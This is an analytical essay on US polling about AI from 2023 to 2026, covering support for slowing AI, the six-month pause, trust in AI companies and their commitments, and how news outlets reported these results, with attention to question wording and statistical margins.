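The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute put this result at the top of its list of findings in August: 72% of voters preferred slowing down the development of AI and 8% preferred speeding it up. AI Impacts lists two questions on speed from that poll, but neither has this pair of numbers. In one, respondents read brief arguments, then 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development". In the other, which AI Impacts lists without arguments, 72% wanted to slow down "development and deployment" and 12% wanted to develop and deploy AI more quickly.

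AIPI may have taken the 72% from one question and the 8% from the other, or AI Impacts may have copied a number wrongly. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) repeats both pairs, but it clearly misprints another figure, giving 58% as the share who "strongly" supported a pause in late August, when the catalogue has 36%. AIPI's release was also inconsistent about its catastrophe finding. The discrepancy can't be resolved without AIPI's original toplines. Both sources give 72%, but the ratio is nine to one if the other figure is 8% and six to one if it is 12%.

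The wording matters more than this discrepancy does. "Slowly and deliberately" combines speed with care, and few people oppose being deliberate, which may be why that version drew ten points more support. The same poll included a third, stronger statement, that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". Agreement dropped to 62% and disagreement rose to 26%, even though acquiescence bias would push answers toward agreement.

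None of these questions let voters say the current pace was about right. Public First offered that option in March 2023, and according to AI Impacts, 39% chose to continue at around the same pace, 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to accelerate. AIPI's poll came four months later, after a lot of alarming news, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 33% and 72%. Many of AIPI's 72% would probably have chosen the current pace if the poll had offered it. In all of the polls, only 8% to 12% of people wanted AI to go faster.

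Support for slowing AI was also lower when a pollster included a full argument against it. In March, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters to choose between a message in favor of slowing AI and one against it. According to AI Impacts, 56% chose the message in favor and 35% chose the one against.

### The six-month pause

YouGov asked several times about the pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023, first on 3 April, in the same poll as its first extinction question (YouGov, 2023). Respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing fears of "profound risks", and then said whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine percent supported it, including 41% who supported it strongly, and 13% opposed it.

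In its follow-up poll of 7 to 11 April, YouGov also tested the wording of the pause question. It randomly gave each of the 1,000 respondents one of three versions. One repeated the original question. Another added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that had "enormous social and economic benefits". The third asked about the pause without mentioning the letter.

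| Fieldwork, 2023 | Pollster and question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | YouGov, citing the letter | 69% | 13% |
| 7–11 April | YouGov, citing the letter | 61% | 19% |
| 7–11 April | YouGov, citing the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| 7–11 April | YouGov, plain question | 57% | 22% |
| 14 April | Rethink Priorities, leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |
| 1–5 June | YouGov, plain question | 56% | 20% |
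| 18–21 July | AIPI, "legally enforced pause" | 49% | 25% |
| 21–27 August | YouGov, plain question | 57% | 19% |

For the plain question in April, AI Impacts gives 58% and 23% instead of YouGov's 57% and 22%. For August, it gives parts that add up to 58%. Rounding can explain these one-point differences.

YouGov concluded from its experiment that wording had little effect, which is a little too strong because only about 333 people answered each version. For groups of that size, the margin of error for a difference is about 7.5 points, even before correcting for weighting. The four-point gap between the original and the plain question could be chance, but the true effect could also be as large as eleven points. Quoting the letter cannot explain all of the support, since a clear majority backed a pause when the question did not mention it.

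It also shows that the change in wording can't explain most of the fall from 69%. Of the people who got exactly the same question a few days later, 61% supported the pause, a drop of eight points, which is more than the roughly six that chance could explain. YouGov pointed out that it ran the earlier poll soon after the letter appeared, so the news may have had less effect by the later one. The surrounding questions had also changed, but the extinction questions that now came first should have increased support for a pause, if they had any effect.

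After April, total support on the plain question stayed almost the same. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), from early June, has 56% in support, 20% opposed and 23% not sure, and the late August survey has 57% in support. But strong support rose from 30% in June to 36% in August, while mild support fell from 26% to 22%. Chance alone would explain a rise of only about four points in strong support, so some supporters may have become more convinced over the summer. The shift could also be due to differences in the other questions asked, many of which YouGov did not publish for the June survey.

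Rethink Priorities found lower support for a pause, at 51%. Elsey and Moss wrote in their question that only "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and they included a short counterargument from other leaders. They think this more neutral framing may explain the difference, but YouGov's version that mentioned critics still drew 60% support. The answer options may matter more, since 20% of respondents in the Rethink Priorities poll chose a neutral answer and only 4% said they didn't know. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose the pause. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed, although Democrats were keener on an FDA-style regulator. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people may have pictured laboratories pausing voluntarily.

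AIPI's question ruled out a voluntary pause by specifying a "legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". It also dropped the six-month limit, at least in the wording AI Impacts gives. Among voters, 49% supported the pause, about eight points below YouGov's August figure, and a quarter opposed it. AIPI accurately described this in its release as "about half" and added that Republicans were in favor by two to one. Some of YouGov's majority probably wanted companies to stop voluntarily, so it can't count as a majority for a law.

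### How firmly people held these opinions

These answers may not reflect strong or settled opinions. Fewer than 1% of respondents named AI in Gallup's regular question on the country's most important problem, according to AI Impacts' September summary. Elsey and Moss estimate that 72% of adults worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives. They also warn that polls on a new and complicated subject may pick up "pseudo-opinions", answers that people produce on the spot when asked. AIPI acknowledged in its founding announcement that AI was less salient than other political issues. Even two years later, when far more people had used the technology, 40% told YouGov that they understood the issues surrounding AI not very much or not at all.

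Supporters outnumbered opponents in all of these polls, usually by two to one or more. Monmouth's 55% to 41% was the main exception. Almost all of the questions found majority support, across different wordings and sponsors, but the workplace question reached only 50% and the legally enforced pause only 49%. The results were also stable. Data for Progress asked about a dedicated federal agency in March and again in September, after a neutral description, and got 62% to 27% both times.

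Stable totals alone wouldn't prove that individuals had settled views, because a crowd of people guessing can produce the same percentages every time. But respondents to Public First's March poll distinguished between moderate and drastic measures, which suggests that their answers had some content. Half liked the idea of an FDA-style agency for new AI models, but only 24% liked a ban on new AI research, and 48% called the ban a bad idea. Guessing would have tended toward an even split, and a general mood of caution would have produced support for almost any restriction.

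In the same poll, 33% of respondents called a new tax on the use of AI models a good idea and 35% called it a bad one, so support for regulation might weaken when people can see its downsides. Most of the regulations that pollsters tested in 2023 had no obvious downside for respondents. But a licensing law might make products more expensive or slow medical research, and opponents would say so in a real campaign. The polls are good evidence that a member of Congress could have voted for AI regulation in 2023 without angering many voters, but much weaker evidence that voters would have punished a member who did nothing, because few ranked AI among the country's main problems.

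### Support since 2023

Later polls found majorities at least as large, though they used different questions. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports an early 2025 poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) that offered several approaches to regulation. 73% supported mandatory safety measures together with approval from a government board before release, 7% preferred no regulation of developers, and 20% were unsure. AIPI's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% picked mandated safety measures when forced to choose among four approaches. A question without a "not sure" option would be expected to produce a higher figure, so the difference doesn't show that opinion had changed.

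The University of Maryland has a better comparison over time, because it repeated its questions. In its later survey, 79% favored requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024, and 78% favored government audits of programs already in use, compared with 77%. Republicans were slightly more favorable than Democrats on both. Respondents were given more information than in most polls. In a questionnaire from August 2025, probably the one behind these results, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) first told them that some AI programs had broken regulations without being instructed to, given incorrect information, made flawed decisions or treated groups unfairly. People who have just read such a list are likely to favor testing, so the small change between surveys is more informative than the high level of support.

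## Trust in AI companies and their promises

The most quoted result on trust from the summer of 2023 is that 82% of voters "don't trust tech executives to regulate AI", as the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) put it in August. AIPI's July poll had asked voters whether they agreed with a statement, which AI Impacts gives as "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry". Among those voters, 82% agreed, 13% disagreed, and about 5% took neither side.

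### The 82% and its wording

Acquiescence bias can raise a figure like this because agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing, especially for someone who has never thought about how an industry regulates itself. If 10% of voters would have agreed with any statement, real distrust was 72%. A pollster can measure the effect by giving half the sample the opposite statement, that executives can be trusted, but AI Impacts lists no such version from this poll.

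AIPI's July poll also asked voters who should regulate AI, and 57% preferred the government while 18% preferred the industry itself. This question is a useful check because neither answer meant agreeing with the pollster, so acquiescence could not favor one side. A majority still opposed self-regulation, but by about three to one rather than about six to one. The 57% may be a little high, since voters read AIPI's brief arguments first. Acquiescence also does not explain the whole 25-point gap, because a voter who trusts neither executives nor Congress would agree with the statement and might then have no preference between regulators.

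The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, fielded on 3 May, probably in 2024, put the same statement to 1,053 people. 73% agreed, half of them only "somewhat", while 14% disagreed and 12% were unsure. Most people rejected another statement, that it didn't matter to them whether AI had generated what they were reading or watching. Only 24% agreed with it, so people who agree with every statement made up at most 24% of the sample. Even if the 2023 poll had included that many, 58% of its voters would still have agreed because they distrusted self-regulation.

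The Tech Oversight Project's *Nationwide Survey* (2023), which gave respondents a reason for each position, found a smaller lead. In that poll, 41% wanted Congress to be the driving force behind AI policy and 20% wanted technology companies in that role. Change Research surveyed 1,208 registered voters for the poll, which was commissioned by a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies.

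### Companies that ask for strict controls

In September the AI Policy Institute reported a seemingly opposite result: 68% of voters thought companies advocating strict safety controls on AI were trying to do what was best for the public, while 31% thought they were acting out of self-interest.

The two results are compatible, because someone can believe that a company means well and still want outsiders to check its work. The July statement was about whether tech executives in general could police their own industry, and the September question was about the motives of companies that ask for controls. If 82% distrusted self-regulation and 68% credited these companies with good motives, at least 50% did both, assuming the two samples represent the same voters and few changed their minds in between. Distrust of self-regulation is also different from dislike of the companies. In a later poll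 by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 61% had a favorable view of Google and 54% of Microsoft.

The 68% is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the two shares add up to 99%, which suggests that respondents had to pick one of two answers. On open-sourcing, 30% of voters in the same poll took no side. If as many had no opinion about the companies' motives and split evenly between the two answers, removing them would leave 53% and 16% of the sample. If they all gave the companies the benefit of the doubt, removing them would leave only 38% and 31%.

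The question also did not allow for mixed motives. A company may sincerely fear accidents and also expect strict rules to burden its smaller rivals. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of the industry, argues for the less charitable view in *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*. West points out that OpenAI attaches qualifiers to its calls for regulation, such as covering only models above a certain threshold, which exempt the products it already sells.

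People readily attribute several motives to AI companies when asked about each one separately. YouGov did this in May 2026, when it interviewed 2,064 adults for CBS News (2026) and asked about four possible aims. Of those adults, 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power and 71% thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must have said yes to both.

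The results also partly reflect how each question describes the companies. The survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *VPA AI Polling Report* (2023), which began two days after AIPI's September poll closed, asked 1,006 adults about four big companies that "dominate" AI. All four had signed the White House commitments in July. In another forced choice, 75% said that big tech should not have so much power, and 25% accepted its dominance for the sake of more effective services. AIPI's question had instead introduced companies by their support for safety.

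### Would the companies keep their promises?

YouGov apparently did not ask about AI companies' voluntary commitments in any survey from July to September 2023, though it left some questions unreported, so this is not certain. AI Impacts lists only one poll on the subject, by Ipsos, which interviewed 1,000 adults on 24 July, three days after the White House ceremony. Only 32% were familiar with the news, so most respondents were judging promises they had just learned about from the questionnaire.

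Ipsos found that 48% agreed with the statement "I trust these tech companies to keep their commitment to responsibly develop AI" and 42% disagreed. Whether that six-point lead is meaningful depends on the margin of error for a difference between two answers in the same poll:

margin = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n) × √DEFF

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n is the sample size, and DEFF is the design effect, which corrects for weighting. Ipsos gives a DEFF of 1.5, which makes the margin about 7 points, even if its opt-in sample behaves like a random one. The public was roughly evenly divided, as Ipsos concluded.

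Ipsos found far more trust than AIPI did, 48% compared with 13%, but respondents expressed trust by agreeing with Ipsos's statement and by disagreeing with AIPI's. For acquiescence alone to explain the gap, at least 35% of people would have to agree with whatever they read, which is more than the ceiling of 24% from AIPI's later survey. The difference in subject must therefore explain some of the gap, since keeping a specific public promise is an easier test than regulating a whole industry.

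In the same poll, 71% agreed that Congress should turn the commitments into legal requirements, while 16% disagreed. People's tendency to agree with survey statements probably raised both this figure and the 48%. Some people wanted a law even though they trusted the companies. Among those who had used an AI chat or text program in the past month, 67% trusted the companies and 80% wanted a law, so at least 47% held both views. The Ipsos sample included only about 150 of these users, so the figures are rough, but the overlap is too large to be due to chance.

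### Distrust of companies and of government

A day after publishing those results, Ipsos released much bleaker ones from a June survey of 1,023 adults. *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) reports that 15% trusted the groups and companies developing AI to act responsibly and 83% did not. Ipsos drew this sample from a randomly recruited panel, so this is the better sample. The change of question explains the gap between the two surveys better than the commitments do. The commitments came between the surveys, but two-thirds of people hadn't heard of them, so they can't have restored much trust by themselves.

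In the June survey, 27% of respondents trusted the federal government to regulate AI and 72% did not. At least 55% of Americans therefore distrusted both the developers and the government. Distrust of the companies varied less by party, ranging from 81% to 86% among Democrats, independents and Republicans, whereas 88% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats distrusted the government on AI.

Many people may have wanted regulation from a government they didn't trust to regulate because they thought a flawed regulator was better than none. This would fit an Ipsos poll from April in which, according to AI Impacts, 75% considered unchecked development of AI the bigger risk and 21% feared that regulation would slow it down.

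Yes-or-no questions also don't measure degrees of trust. The same April poll asked how much people trusted companies to develop AI carefully and with the public's well-being in mind. Only 2% trusted them a great deal, 21% somewhat, 36% a little, and 39% not at all. A person with a little trust could easily have been among the 83% in June.

Responses probably also depend on whom the question names. In a 2020 survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also in AI Impacts' catalogue, Americans distrusted Facebook, the White House and Congress to keep society's interest in mind on AI, and trusted university and industry scientists most. AIPI asked about executives, and a statement about researchers at the same companies might have drawn less agreement.

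### From question to headline

AIPI was the first to change the wording of its own result. It wrote at the top of its August release that most voters didn't trust executives to "self-regulate", but shortened this to "regulate AI" in its list of findings. The shorter version leaves out the idea of an industry regulating itself, which is what voters had judged.

Axios' *Exclusive poll* repeated the shorter version under the headline "Americans distrust AI giants", although the statement named no companies. Axios also cited the 82% as evidence that voters preferred federal regulation to self-regulation, but the figure for that preference was 57%. It called the poll an example of "slowly eroding trust in tech companies", but a single poll can't show erosion. It did warn that support for regulation didn't mean trust in politicians, and cited a KPMG study in which 49% of Americans had confidence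 in the government's ability to regulate AI.

The Hill kept the word "self-regulate" and stayed closest to the question. The Washington Examiner wrote that 82% distrusted executives "to make wise decisions with their own creation", while 13% trusted them. The Examiner thus replaced a judgment about regulation with one about competence, and it counted everyone who rejected a sweeping negative statement as trusting. None of the three outlets told readers that voters had been agreeing with a prewritten statement.

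Tech Newsday's *Public calls for AI regulation in new survey* (2023) went further and reported that 18% would trust tech leaders to control AI. That figure probably comes from subtracting the 82% who expressed distrust from 100%, which counts undecided voters as trusting. The article also attributed support for a federal agency to this distrust, but the published results don't show why voters supported one. The advocacy group Public Citizen listed the poll under the claim that Americans reject industry self-regulation "By a 6-1 Margin". That ratio comes from the agree-or-disagree statement. The direct choice between regulators gave a margin of about three to one, which is still wide and is sounder to quote.

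### Trust since 2023

Trust in the leaders of AI companies was about as low three years later. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 3% of Americans said they had a lot of trust in them, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none. This question is a useful check on the 2023 results because it didn't ask people to agree with a negative statement.

| Date | Poll | Subject | Trust | Distrust |
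|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Ipsos, according to AI Impacts | Companies developing AI carefully | 23% | 75% |
| June 2023 | Ipsos | Developers acting responsibly | 15% | 83% |
| July 2023 | AIPI/YouGov, according to AI Impacts | Executives regulating their own industry | 13% | 82% |
| July 2023 | Ipsos | Companies keeping their commitments | 48% | 42% |
| May, probably 2024 | Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | Executives regulating their own industry | 14% | 73% |
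| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Leaders of AI companies | 24% | 74% |

Ipsos's April 2023 survey used a similar four-step scale, and its totals are within a point of Quinnipiac's. The share with no trust at all was six points higher in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, but this is weak evidence of a change because the pollsters and wording differed.

The totals at each end are similar, but opinion may have changed in between. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults grew more skeptical of businesses' use of it. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* (2026) reports from the same survey that 31% did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly. That question covers any business that uses AI, not only those that build it. In March 2026, a larger share, 76%, told the Quinnipiac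 University Poll (2026) that businesses weren't transparent enough about their use of AI, compared with 73% a year earlier.

Republicans were slightly more distrustful of AI developers than Democrats in 2023, but Axios (2026) reports that they had become significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies. In the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Trust in the government as a regulator has shifted in the same direction. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in a February survey, Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, the reverse of what Ipsos found in 2023. The obvious explanation is the change of president in January 2025, which suggests that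 people answer such questions partly with the current administration in mind.

Despite distrust of AI companies, *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters agreed little on who should regulate AI, though eight in ten favored a careful approach to it.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a new set of voluntary safety standards. The headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes them as "morally binding". There seems to be no poll yet on whether Americans expect the companies to keep these promises. Quinnipiac released its poll results the next day, so its respondents almost certainly answered before the signing. Of them, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed this.
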